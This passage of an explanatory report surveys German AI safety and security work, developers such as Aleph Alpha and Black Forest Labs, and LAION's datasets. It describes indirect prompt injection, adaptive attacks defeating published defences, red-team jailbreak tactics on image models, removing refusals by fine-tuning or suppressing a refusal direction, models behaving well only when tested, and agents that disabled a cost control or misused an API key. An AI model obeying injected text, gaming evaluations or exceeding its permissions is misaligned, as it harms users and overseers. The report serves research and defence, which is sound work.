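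Where a group's members come from is not evidence of a leak, and academics publish much of this research anyway. It is harder to decide what to do with results that help attackers before anyone has a defence. Asar and colleagues asked the government whether CISPA had checked its joint papers with Chinese institutions against export rules. The papers covered manipulating AI models and planting backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger). Anyone in Germany who studies dangerous abilities of models faces the same problem, including the national institute that Saarbrücken hoped to host.

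### ELSA and the case for guarantees

Fritz also coordinates ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network that began in September 2022 with 26 members. The EU contributed about 7.5 million euros, and Britain and Switzerland another 2.5 million. Fifteen more institutions joined in 2025, bringing the total to over 40, according to Modena ELLIS Unit's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members*. Engel (2025) reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* that by June 2025 the network's researchers had published more than 220 papers and the network had given twelve small companies 60,000 euros each.

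ELSA's founders wanted to replace rules of thumb with guarantees. Relying on heuristics alone leads to arms races with attackers, according to ELLIS Freiburg's *What is ELSA?*, and won't produce reliable security. One example of a guarantee is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019. An image classifier looks at many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and the most frequent answer wins. If the winning answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the result:

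R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. R limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A single colour value may shift by 0.64 if all the others stay the same. If the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value may shift by less than half of one of the 255 usual brightness steps.

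The guarantee holds against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented, but it covers very little. The results that ELSA (2026) lists include a paper by Anani, Lorenz, Fritz and colleagues that extends the method to explanations, certifying which pixels will still count as important for a decision after a small change to the image.

ELSA's members also advised the EU's AI Office, joining a panel on loss of control at one of its workshops and writing a study on techniques for the AI Act's transparency rules. The network's EU funding ended on 31 August 2026, the day AISI Deutschland opened. In April ELSA listed several possible successors, including a proposal to the German research ministry that was still in preparation.

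### Orders hidden in a text

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi (now in Tübingen) and colleagues, several of them at CISPA, described an attack called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives one stream of text containing the developer's rules, the user's request and any web page or e-mail it has to process. Nothing in it reliably marks which parts are instructions, so the model may carry out an instruction that an attacker has put in a web page.

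The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only to something the model will read. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot that only summarises pages may produce a false summary, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox could send out private letters.

Database engineers largely solved a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into web forms, by sending commands and data separately. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2025), by Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, including Fritz, tests how well language models distinguish between the two. The researchers put the same small question once among the instructions and once in the text that the model was only supposed to process. A model that kept instructions and data apart would answer only in the first case. None of the tested models did this well, and careful prompts and additional training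 either helped little or made the models less useful.

Another defence is to detect when a model strays from the user's task. In *Get My Drift?* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, again including Fritz, compared a model's internal activity before and after it read an outside text. A simple classifier could tell from the difference, with very few errors, whether the text had pulled the model away from the task. It also worked on types of attack that were not in its training data.

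Such results are weak evidence of how a defence would hold up against an attacker who knows it. In a 2024 contest that Schönherr and Fritz helped to organise, teams built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret, and other teams tried to extract it. Every defence failed at least once. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting the attacks to each defence. The adapted attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates close to zero.

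Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, took a more promising approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assume that some attacks on the model will succeed and limit what can happen when they do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it. A second model reads the untrusted texts but can't use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break a rule, such as sending a document to an address that came from an untrusted text. The system solved 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one. However, somebody has to write the rules, and a false statement in a document can still end up in a summary.

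Models have also become harder to fool. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that only about 1 per cent of attacks on its browser agent succeeded with Claude Opus 4.5, but said that this was still a real risk. According to DFKI's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly found that developers' safeguards had become more sophisticated but remained vulnerable, and that more developers were combining several layers of protection.

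### What models give away about their training

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models usually fit their training examples slightly better than new ones, so a surprisingly good fit suggests that the record was among them. This can expose private facts. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the data learns the diagnosis.

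Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, including Boenisch and Dziedzic, applied the test to image generators in *Privacy Attacks on Image Autoregressive Models* (2025). Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, much as language models build a text, while the more common diffusion models start from noise and gradually remove it. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of images the model had not trained on, the team's attack recognised more than 85 per cent of an autoregressive model's training images, while comparable attacks on diffusion models recognised fewer than 7 per cent. To show that a model had trained on a whole collection of images, the team needed fewer than ten of them for an autoregressive model, compared with about 200 for a diffusion model. The team also extracted 698 training images from one autoregressive model.

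The reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the tested images come from the training data. If 500 of 1,000 images do, the attack finds 425 of them at a detection rate of 85 per cent and raises five false alarms. If only ten do, it finds eight or nine and raises about ten false alarms, so slightly fewer than half of its positive results are correct.

The autoregressive models were as good as diffusion models and faster, so a company that switched to them for these reasons would have leaked more information about its training data without noticing. The danger looks smaller for language models, because Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found in 2025 that even strong attacks did only moderately better than guessing under realistic conditions. This is good for privacy, but evaluators will find it harder to use the same technique to check whether a model was trained on their safety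 test.

### From oversight to inspection

DFKI runs a centre for trusted AI called CERTAIN, which studies, among other things, when a human can usefully intervene in a running system. Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out the conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Supervisors need enough power over the system, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. An employee who approves an agent's actions every few seconds without time to read them has the power but lacks the understanding. These conditions help assess whether the oversight that the AI Act requires works in practice.

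In Darmstadt, the Technical University, a DFKI laboratory and hessian.AI, the joint AI centre of Hesse's universities, work closely together. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), by Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues in Darmstadt and elsewhere, tested ten language models with 15,000 risky requests in each of five languages, including German. Some models answered a type of request safely in one language and unsafely in another, so a model that does well in English may still give unsafe answers in German.

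The Munich graduate school relAI, run by the city's two large universities, trains master's and doctoral students in reliable AI. One of its directors, Stephan Günnemann, wrote *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) with Yan Scholten and Leo Schwinn. They studied models that developers had tried to make forget certain information. Evaluators often check only a model's most likely answer, although users get answers drawn at random from many possible ones. If one answer in a hundred contains that information, this check will probably miss it, but somebody who asks a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. The check can miss rare dangerous behaviour in the same way.

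Fraunhofer IAIS, in Sankt Augustin near Bonn, turned such concerns into an inspection procedure. Its AI assessment catalogue, by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2021), covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and privacy. For each of these, the developer first estimates how much harm a failure could do in the intended use, then sets measurable targets, documents what it has done to meet them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also has to discuss conflicts, such as when protecting privacy makes a system less accurate. A firm could use this well for software that sorts job applications, but estimating the harm is difficult for a model without a fixed use.

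The AI safety institute of the aerospace centre DLR, in Sankt Augustin and Ulm, works mainly on vehicles and transport. DLR says one of the institute's questions is when authorities may approve an AI system that keeps updating itself. Approval normally applies to a version that inspectors have examined, so each update could undermine it. Testing comes before approval, and in 2024 Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the institute developed a way to generate test scenarios for AI in aviation automatically from a formal description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

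BIFOLD, an AI institute in Berlin run by the Technical University and the Charité hospital, is strong in explainability. Its researchers often mention Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums in Berlin around 1904 but was reading the questioner's body language. Klaus-Robert Müller, a director of BIFOLD, and others found an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. In 2025, Kauffmann, Dippel, Müller and colleagues showed that such errors are common in models that learn without labels. Companies build many products on these models, and those products can inherit the flaw. Ordinary accuracy tests won't find it as long as the misleading clue is present in the test data.

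### Does this help against loss of control?

The best argument that security research contributes to AI safety is that a model would need passwords, money or computers to escape control. Security researchers know how to restrict access to all of these, even without knowing the model's goals. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) builds on this idea, treating a capable model as a possible enemy and examining whether the measures around it would still hold. Separating planning from reading to protect against prompt injection follows the same principle.

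Tübingen's experiments offer some support for this. One agent could disable a cost control only because it had the necessary permission. Another used an OpenAI key to generate training data, which a key that worked only for its approved purpose would have prevented.

Sceptics reply that security tests assume that the system under test isn't trying to pass them. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it and misbehave later, and the Tübingen work on test awareness gives some reason for concern. They also argue that existing guarantees cover the wrong properties. A proof that small changes to a picture won't alter a model's answer doesn't show what goals the model has, and a model that ignores every stranger's instructions could pursue a wrong aim of its own all the more reliably. Inspection catalogues start from a known use and a known harm, and both are missing here.

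Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, has a different priority. In the DFKI release *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit*, he called faulty AI systems the greatest danger, because they could gradually influence society as they become part of everyday life. He recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine learning from data with formally written knowledge, and more investment in safety technology rather than regulation alone. On this view, reliability research is justified even without the risk of losing control of AI, which the same release describes as controversial.

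Whether security measures are enough depends mostly on how capable a model is compared with the people and programs guarding it. Security research is useful now because tighter permissions would prevent many of the violations recorded among the agents of 2026. It would help less with a model that can find flaws in the software meant to contain it. The guards would have to understand what such a model is trying to do, but the explanation methods developed in Berlin and elsewhere mostly show which parts of an input led to an answer and are far from revealing a model's plans.

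## How do German AI developers handle safety?

Researchers in Tübingen and Saarbrücken mostly test models from American or Chinese companies, because Germany has few AI developers. The two best known are Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which builds language models for governments and industry, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, which builds image generators. Groups of research institutes have also trained language models with public money.

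How far these developers are from the frontier depends on the kind of model. Aleph Alpha's newest language model, Kolibri-1, came out on 3 October 2026. Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, reports that it has 78.1 billion parameters and that the company trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, using 768 Nvidia processors. Kolibri is a "mixture of experts", a model with many small sub-networks that sends each token through only a few of them, so only 3.46 billion parameters work on any one token. A common rule of thumb puts the training effort at six operations per active parameter and token:

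6 × 3.46 billion × 24 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

Kolibri's estimated training compute is about five times the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models and a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The estimate is rough and leaves out trial runs, but Kolibri would still be an ordinary general-purpose model unless the estimate were about five times too high or twenty times too low.

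Kolibri also trails some rivals in performance. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) concludes that it isn't the strongest open-weight reasoning model, and that the reasons to choose it are its German, its fit with European law and a certain efficiency. CzechCrunch's *Evropa se po čase ozvala s novým AI modelem* adds that it lags behind the strongest systems in some tests, even though the models it was compared with dated from the spring. In Aleph Alpha's own evaluation, Kolibri beat every model of similar size that the company included, in both German and English.

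Black Forest Labs is much closer to the top of its field. The company says that its FLUX models lead among open-weight image models and that its founders made three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. These are its own claims, but they matter for safety policy because a developer can be far behind in one kind of AI and ahead in another.

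### Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in 2019, and many people saw it as Germany's answer to OpenAI. According to StartupCafe's *Un laborator AI canadian cumpără un startup german*, it raised at least 500 million euros from investors including SAP, Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* puts its 2023 revenue at less than one million euros. In September 2024 the company stopped competing with the big language models. Andrulis told Bloomberg that a European model on its own "doesn't justify the investment", according to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and left in 2026.

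Kolibri shows that Aleph Alpha never stopped training models altogether. It now makes specialised ones for public authorities and regulated industries. On 16 September 2026 the company signed a merger agreement with Cohere, a language model developer in Toronto. The combined business will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg remains a research centre. cash.ch's *Aleph Alpha* describes the deal as effectively a takeover. A Handelsblatt report reprinted by Infinity Compliance supports that reading, since it says Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90 per cent of the combined company. The Schwarz Group is adding 500 million euros in financing. In early October the deal still needed regulatory approval, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha (2026) expected to complete it later in the year.

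Cohere and Aleph Alpha promise safeguards for "operational control, accountability, and compliance", by which they mean handling sensitive data and technology under Canadian and German law, not preventing loss of control over AI. Cohere was among the companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. No German company made that promise, so the merger may bring Aleph Alpha's models under such a framework for the first time.

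Aleph Alpha mainly offers its customers sovereignty. A ministry can run its Kolibri model on the ministry's own servers, so the data never leave the building and no foreign supplier can alter the model or switch it off. This is a security benefit, especially for an authority that fears a political dispute with the supplier's home country. It also means that Aleph Alpha can't withdraw a version if someone later finds a dangerous fault in it.

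The company has also worked on reliability. It trained Kolibri to admit when the documents at hand don't contain an answer, and in tests designed to provoke invented answers, the model declined to reply in 44 per cent of cases, according to CzechCrunch. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the other answers were wrong and how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

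Aleph Alpha's earlier model Pharia-1, from 2024, shows how customers' wishes can conflict with safeguards. The company wrote that users could align the model to their preferences, which made it suitable for critical applications "without the risk of shutdown behavior", apparently meaning that it would not refuse to answer. An engineer at a car manufacturer has good reason to want that, but refusal is also the main way to keep a language model from giving dangerous help. Aleph Alpha released a second version with additional guardrails and let customers choose between the two.

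Aleph Alpha's record on transparency has improved. The European Open Source AI Index found so little documentation for Luminous, the company's first family of models, that it questioned whether Luminous had ever been a working language model. That suspicion seems exaggerated, but outsiders could not easily refute it. For Pharia-1, the index found a model card, a document that describes how a model works and where it fails. The card included a fair amount on risks and limitations, but the index found no detailed account of the training data. Kolibri has both a model card and a 189-page technical report.

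In the card, for example, Aleph Alpha discloses that it used Google's Gemma 4 to rephrase English web texts, the French company Mistral's NeMo to rephrase German ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to label data for its quality filters. It then filtered the training data for political bias, which it had measured in Chinese open models. These details help safety researchers choose a model to check Kolibri's answers, since the Tübingen work on oversight suggests that a related model might overlook Kolibri's mistakes. Aleph Alpha and the Technical University of Darmstadt also run Lab 1141, where, according to Aleph Alpha, doctoral students and postdocs try to make AI explainable and interpretable.

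On 29 July 2025 Aleph Alpha announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). The company had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, but in *A Signature and a Stance* it says that progress comes from engaging with rules rather than resisting them. It praises the Code for its transparency, enforcement through dialogue, and obligations that grow with the size of the provider.

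By signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Aleph Alpha promised to document its models and respect copyright, but the Code does not require it to test whether they could help somebody build a weapon. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Shortly before the signing was announced, MLex's *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* reported that the company would endorse the parts on transparency and copyright.

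### Black Forest Labs

Black Forest Labs has to deal with people who use image generators to make pictures of child sexual abuse, or sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Its FLUX.2 models, which it began releasing in November 2025, can edit existing pictures as well as create new ones, so an abuser can upload a photograph of a real person and ask for a nude version.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes safeguards at each stage of a model's life. Before training, the company filters nude and pornographic material out of the data. This matters even when the material is legal, since a model that has learned about both children and pornography might combine the two. The company also removes known abuse images with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity that it joined in March 2025, according to IWF (2025). After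 the main training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts.

On its own online service, Black Forest Labs also filters content, reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and attaches data to each picture identifying it as AI-generated. People who download a model get the filters as a separate component and only a link to the labelling standard. Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha have both signed a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission, but pictures made with a downloaded model may still carry no label.

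Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to attack all five FLUX.2 models before release. Cinder's testers asked for forbidden pictures outright, hid the requests in a harmless context, misspelled key words, or assembled a forbidden scene from permitted parts. They also uploaded photographs and tried to get the models to undress the people in them, make them look younger, or merge several people into one sexual scene. Human reviewers classified the results, counting a picture as non-consensual intimate imagery if, among other things, the person was undressed and still identifiable.

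When Cinder tested the FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts, they produced forbidden pictures less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Cinder also tested earlier versions of the FLUX.2 models and found that fine-tuning had reduced the number of forbidden pictures by between 77 and 98 per cent. According to the company, ordinary moderation by whoever runs the model can remove nearly all of the rest.

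These are better data than most image developers offer, but the company commissioned the test and reported the results itself. It gives failure rates only relative to the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a reader can't tell how often FLUX.2 failed in absolute terms. If the Tencent model had produced a forbidden picture for half of 3,800 prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would still have produced about 190, so a patient abuser could still succeed.

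Another firm, ActiveFence, attacked FLUX models with hundreds of prompts and found problems with intimate imagery, child safety and deepfakes, which led to targeted retraining. The source, Grove Ventures' *ActiveFence Partners with Black Forest Labs to Strengthen Safety for FLUX*, is an investor's page and gives no failure rates.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's test did not cover models that users modify after downloading. Users commonly do this with a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches an image model a new style, person or subject. A LoRA trained on pornography could restore what the company removed. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power this takes, and it relies on websites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI to remove abusive add-ons. That expectation is plausible, because a model that has never seen certain material has more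 to learn, but nobody has measured the extra effort, which could be anywhere from an afternoon to weeks.

Black Forest Labs combines open-weight models with stronger commercial ones, a policy that its *FLUX.2* (2025) calls "open core". FLUX.2 dev, with 32 billion parameters, and the larger klein models, with nine billion, are free for personal and research use. The four-billion-parameter klein models come under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Unlike the licences for the most capable models, Apache 2.0 does not forbid unlawful use or require filters. The smallest models are the easiest to run at home, which makes their built-in safeguards especially important. In Cinder's tests, the klein models had the fewest weaknesses.

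The openness does not extend to the training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* records no list of data sources for FLUX.2 dev, and users can obtain its weights only through a gated page. Outside researchers can therefore examine what the model does but can't check how well the company filtered its data, a question that also arose in the dispute over LAION's datasets.

### Publicly funded models

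A consortium that included two Fraunhofer institutes, DFKI, the Jülich research centre and Aleph Alpha released Teuken 7B in November 2024, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*. The developers trained the seven-billion-parameter model on texts in all 24 official EU languages. This makes it harder to test because, as the Darmstadt study showed, safe answers in one language don't guarantee safe answers in another.

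A newer consortium of research institutes and start-ups built Soofi S, a language model for industry trained entirely on German computers (technical report in Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B*, 2026). The consortium first released a base model without post-training and plans versions for dialogue and agents, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, so a firm that adapts the base model has to add that protection itself.

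OpenEuroLLM is a European project to develop open-source language models. It has 20 partners, including companies, universities and computing centres, and StartupCafe lists Aleph Alpha as a member.

### What the developers have published

The table is current as of early October 2026. "None found" refers to public documents, and a developer may have unpublished rules or tests.

| Developer or model | Safety framework | Model card | External safety testing | Incident contact | Code of Practice |
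|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | None found | Yes, for Pharia-1 and Kolibri-1 | None found | None found | Signed |
| Black Forest Labs | Description of safeguards against image abuse; none found for catastrophic risks | Yes | Cinder and ActiveFence, both working with the company | Safety e-mail address | Signed |
| Teuken 7B | None found | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Soofi S | None found | None found, but a technical report | None found | None found | None found |
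| OpenEuroLLM | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The gaps have different causes. A company with paying customers has a reputation to protect and somebody in charge, but a research consortium may dissolve when its funding ends, leaving it unclear who would respond to a report of a dangerous fault.

### Does a company behind the frontier need a policy on catastrophic risk?

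A developer like Aleph Alpha can make a good case that it doesn't need to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Such abilities would appear first in the strongest models. Anyone looking for that help would use one of those, or a stronger open-weight model, so releasing Kolibri adds very little to the danger. Testing also requires specialists in biology and cyberattacks, and Aleph Alpha has only about 200 experts. For similar reasons, EU law applies systemic-risk duties only to the most advanced models.

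One reply is that some serious harms don't require a very capable model. FLUX.2 klein, with four billion parameters, can produce a picture in less than a second, according to NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, and runs on an ordinary graphics card. A faked nude picture harms its victim whether or not more powerful models exist. This is a strong argument for a policy on misuse, and Black Forest Labs has accepted it in practice. It is a weaker argument for a policy on catastrophes, because image abuse harms people one by one and doesn't require a model that can plan or deceive.

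Open weights strengthen the case for a wider policy. A company decides only once whether to release a model, based on what people can do with it at the time. Others may later fine-tune it, give it tools or combine it with better software. Kolibri can already call other programs, so customers can build agents on it, and those agents will encounter the kind of hidden instructions that CISPA's researchers have studied.

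Black Forest Labs had Cinder test rival models to find out how much risk its release would add to what was already available. This comparison is sensible, but if every developer makes it, each can point to the others and nobody is responsible for the total risk. It also doesn't work for whichever model is ahead. Black Forest Labs says it leads in open-weight image models, so it can't excuse itself as a company behind the frontier.

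The gap in language models may not last either. Each year developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, and a mixture-of-experts model needs few FLOPs for its size. The Schwarz Group, whose cloud business will supply Cohere with computing power, is paying for a German data centre that could hold up to 100,000 AI chips, about 130 times as many as Aleph Alpha used for Kolibri. Cohere would presumably get only some of them.

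For Kolibri as it stands, a full safety framework like those the largest American developers publish would be mostly paperwork. The company could publish a page stating at what level of computation or performance it would start testing for dangerous abilities, and who could then stop a release. This would take little work and would be ready before anyone needed it. Publishing an address where outsiders can report a dangerous fault would take even less work, and among these developers only Black Forest Labs appears to have done so.

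## What does LAION argue for, and why is it disputed?

Black Forest Labs keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't check how the company filtered it. LAION (Large-scale AI Open Network), a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes training data for anyone to download. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Since 2023 LAION has also argued that openness makes AI safer.

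Christoph Schuhmann, a high school physics and computer science teacher, founded LAION with a few volunteers. According to *LAION Roars*, he has refused job offers from several tech firms. LAION paid its first server bills with crowdfunding, a donation from Hugging Face, and between $9,000 and $10,000 from Emad Mostaque. Mostaque's company Stability AI then trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion of LAION's images.

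LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, runs a laboratory at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, part of a publicly funded Helmholtz research centre west of Cologne. LAION's *The network* lists 21 people, including Jitsev, three members of his laboratory (Mehdi Cherti, Gijs Wijngaard and Marianna Nezhurina, who is also a doctoral student in Tübingen) and Robin Rombach, a co-founder of Black Forest Labs. Jülich provides LAION with salaried scientists and computing power, and LAION trained some of its open models on the centre's JUWELS Booster supercomputer. According to Helmholtz, the models that Jitsev and his LAION team developed have been downloaded more than 100 million times.

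### How LAION built LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a short description. It doesn't contain the images themselves. LAION took both the links and the descriptions from Common Crawl, an American archive of web pages. The descriptions are mostly captions that website owners write for people who can't see the picture, and many are useless, such as "IMG_0372". LAION therefore downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to check whether each one matched its text.

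CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, v, and a text into a list of the same length, t. OpenAI trained it so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. LAION's score was the cosine of the angle between the two:

s = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|)

The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they have nothing in common. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and used a slightly lower limit for other languages. These limits removed about nine in ten candidates. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that 2.32 billion of the remaining pairs are in English and that the team used the data to reproduce well-known models, including CLIP.

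A high score means only that the text fits the picture, so an illegal picture with an accurate caption also scores well. LAION's team left objectionable content in and gave each entry an estimate of how likely the image was to be pornographic, which users could choose to filter by.

### A CERN for open AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. LAION replied with a petition on 29 March. *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain and other countries to build a public supercomputing centre for open-source AI, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN and equipped with at least 100,000 AI chips.

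Schuhmann and colleagues argued that companies and states would carry on in secret during a pause, while public researchers would lose the chance to examine the most advanced systems. LAION's website calls the pause "understandable but untenable", while the version of the petition that people could sign called it "misguided". Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) also treated the petition as an alternative to the moratorium.

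The petition addressed danger in one respect, by proposing that the centre have safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology. Recognised experts would do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions. The laboratories' results would be public, and so would the centre's models. But a biology laboratory can publish a paper on a virus without distributing the virus. The petition doesn't explain what should happen if a safety laboratory finds that one of the centre's own models is too dangerous to release.

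The CERN comparison is also weak because, as Chatham House points out, CERN has historically done fundamental science and has not developed technical standards or benchmarks, which are a large part of what AI safety bodies do. CERN does show that countries can pool money and expertise for expensive machines, which was the part LAION needed most. LAION's petition had collected 3,627 signatures by 28 June 2023 and is marked as failed on its openPetition page, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023). The idea continued in a separate proposal, CFG's *CERN for AI*, which says that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem and that the EU can't rely on foreign companies or on regulation alone to solve it.

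### The letter to the European Parliament

LAION's next appeal had more prominent support. On 28 April 2023, while the European Parliament was preparing its position on the AI Act, LAION published *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. The signatories included the research network ELLIS, the German AI Association (more than 400 companies), Bernhard Schölkopf of Tübingen and Antonio Krüger of DFKI. Some had an economic interest in lighter rules, but others were among the country's best-known researchers on trustworthy AI.

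In the letter, LAION welcomed regulation and asked for three changes. It wanted Parliament to make sure that open-source developers could reasonably comply with the Act, and to exempt them from rules meant for closed services such as ChatGPT. It wanted requirements to depend on a model's actual risk. It also wanted the EU to build public supercomputers where the riskiest systems could be tested under strict security. LAION criticised the term "general purpose AI" as too vague, because a system's risk depends on its data, computing power and use. The final Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, which is fairly close to the first two requests.

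The letter openly acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that others with no formal relationship to the developer can modify a model once it is released. "That is intentional," the letter says. LAION argues that this freedom lets small firms and universities build on a model. Critics say it is also why a developer's safeguards don't last.

### What Stanford found in the dataset

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B linked to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Because possessing such images is a crime, David Thiel, who wrote the report, could not look through the pictures himself. He used LAION's own scores to select the entries most likely to be pornographic, then had the linked images checked with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A search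 for pictures resembling the matches found further candidates, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered 3,226 a serious undercount because many links no longer worked and fingerprints can only find images that somebody has already reported. He thought a few thousand such images probably had some influence on image generators, but that nobody could say how much, because a model can produce abuse images without having seen any.

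LAION took the dataset offline and responded in a note called "Safety Review for LAION 5B", which it still lists under *Ideas & discussion*. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre had supplied fingerprints of known images and links, so LAION could find matches without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Stanford's higher figure also includes suspected images. LAION says Re-LAION-5B has 5.5 billion pairs, down from 5.85 billion in the original, and the abuse links explain almost none of the difference.

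The cleaning was thorough by the standards of the field, but it came more than two years after LAION began collecting the data. By then, others had copied the old list and developers had trained models on it. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards, but neither he nor LAION could make anyone delete existing copies.

### Does openness make AI safer?

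The Stanford report is good evidence for LAION's claim that outsiders can find faults in open systems. Thiel could examine the dataset only because it was public, and he used LAION's own scores to decide where to look. The risk of public embarrassment led LAION to repair the dataset. Companies that train on secret collections of web images may have the same problem, but outside researchers cannot check.

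Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments on test awareness support the same argument for models, since researchers can't examine a model's internal activity when a company only sells its answers over the internet. LAION's letter promised this kind of research, saying that open models would help scientists explain how AI works. But the argument depends on defenders finding a fault and acting on it before attackers use it. With LAION-5B, defenders needed two years, and the search took only one determined researcher once he had started.

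Openness also makes it easier to remove safeguards. Closed models have this problem too. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and it began to follow harmful requests. But OpenAI could block such training or close the user's account, which no one can do for a model on somebody's own computer. In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in the models' internal activity, and that suppressing it made them stop refusing. This discovery needed open weights and was useful for understanding how refusal works, but it also showed how to remove it.

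LAION's third argument is that if only a few companies control the best models, governments and universities depend on them and have little say in what they do. Open weights reduce this dependence because users can keep a model even if its developer changes the terms. They do less to widen access to training, which takes thousands of chips. Stability AI could turn LAION's free data into a product because it had the computers. The petition therefore asked for a public supercomputer. Without one, openness mostly gives people access to what large companies decide to give away. People worried about catastrophic risk add that a dangerous ability is bad in the hands of five companies but could be worse in everyone's, because one malicious user is enough to do the damage.

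The strength of the objections depends on what the developer releases. LAION could correct its dataset, although late, and a faulty list of links can do only limited harm. Mistakenly releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon would be permanent. The sensible rule is probably to publish data and weaker models freely, but to test strong models for dangerous abilities before release. LAION comes close to this in its letter, where it asks for rules in proportion to risk and secure tests for the riskiest systems, but it does not say who would decide that a model must stay closed.

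### Kneschke v. LAION

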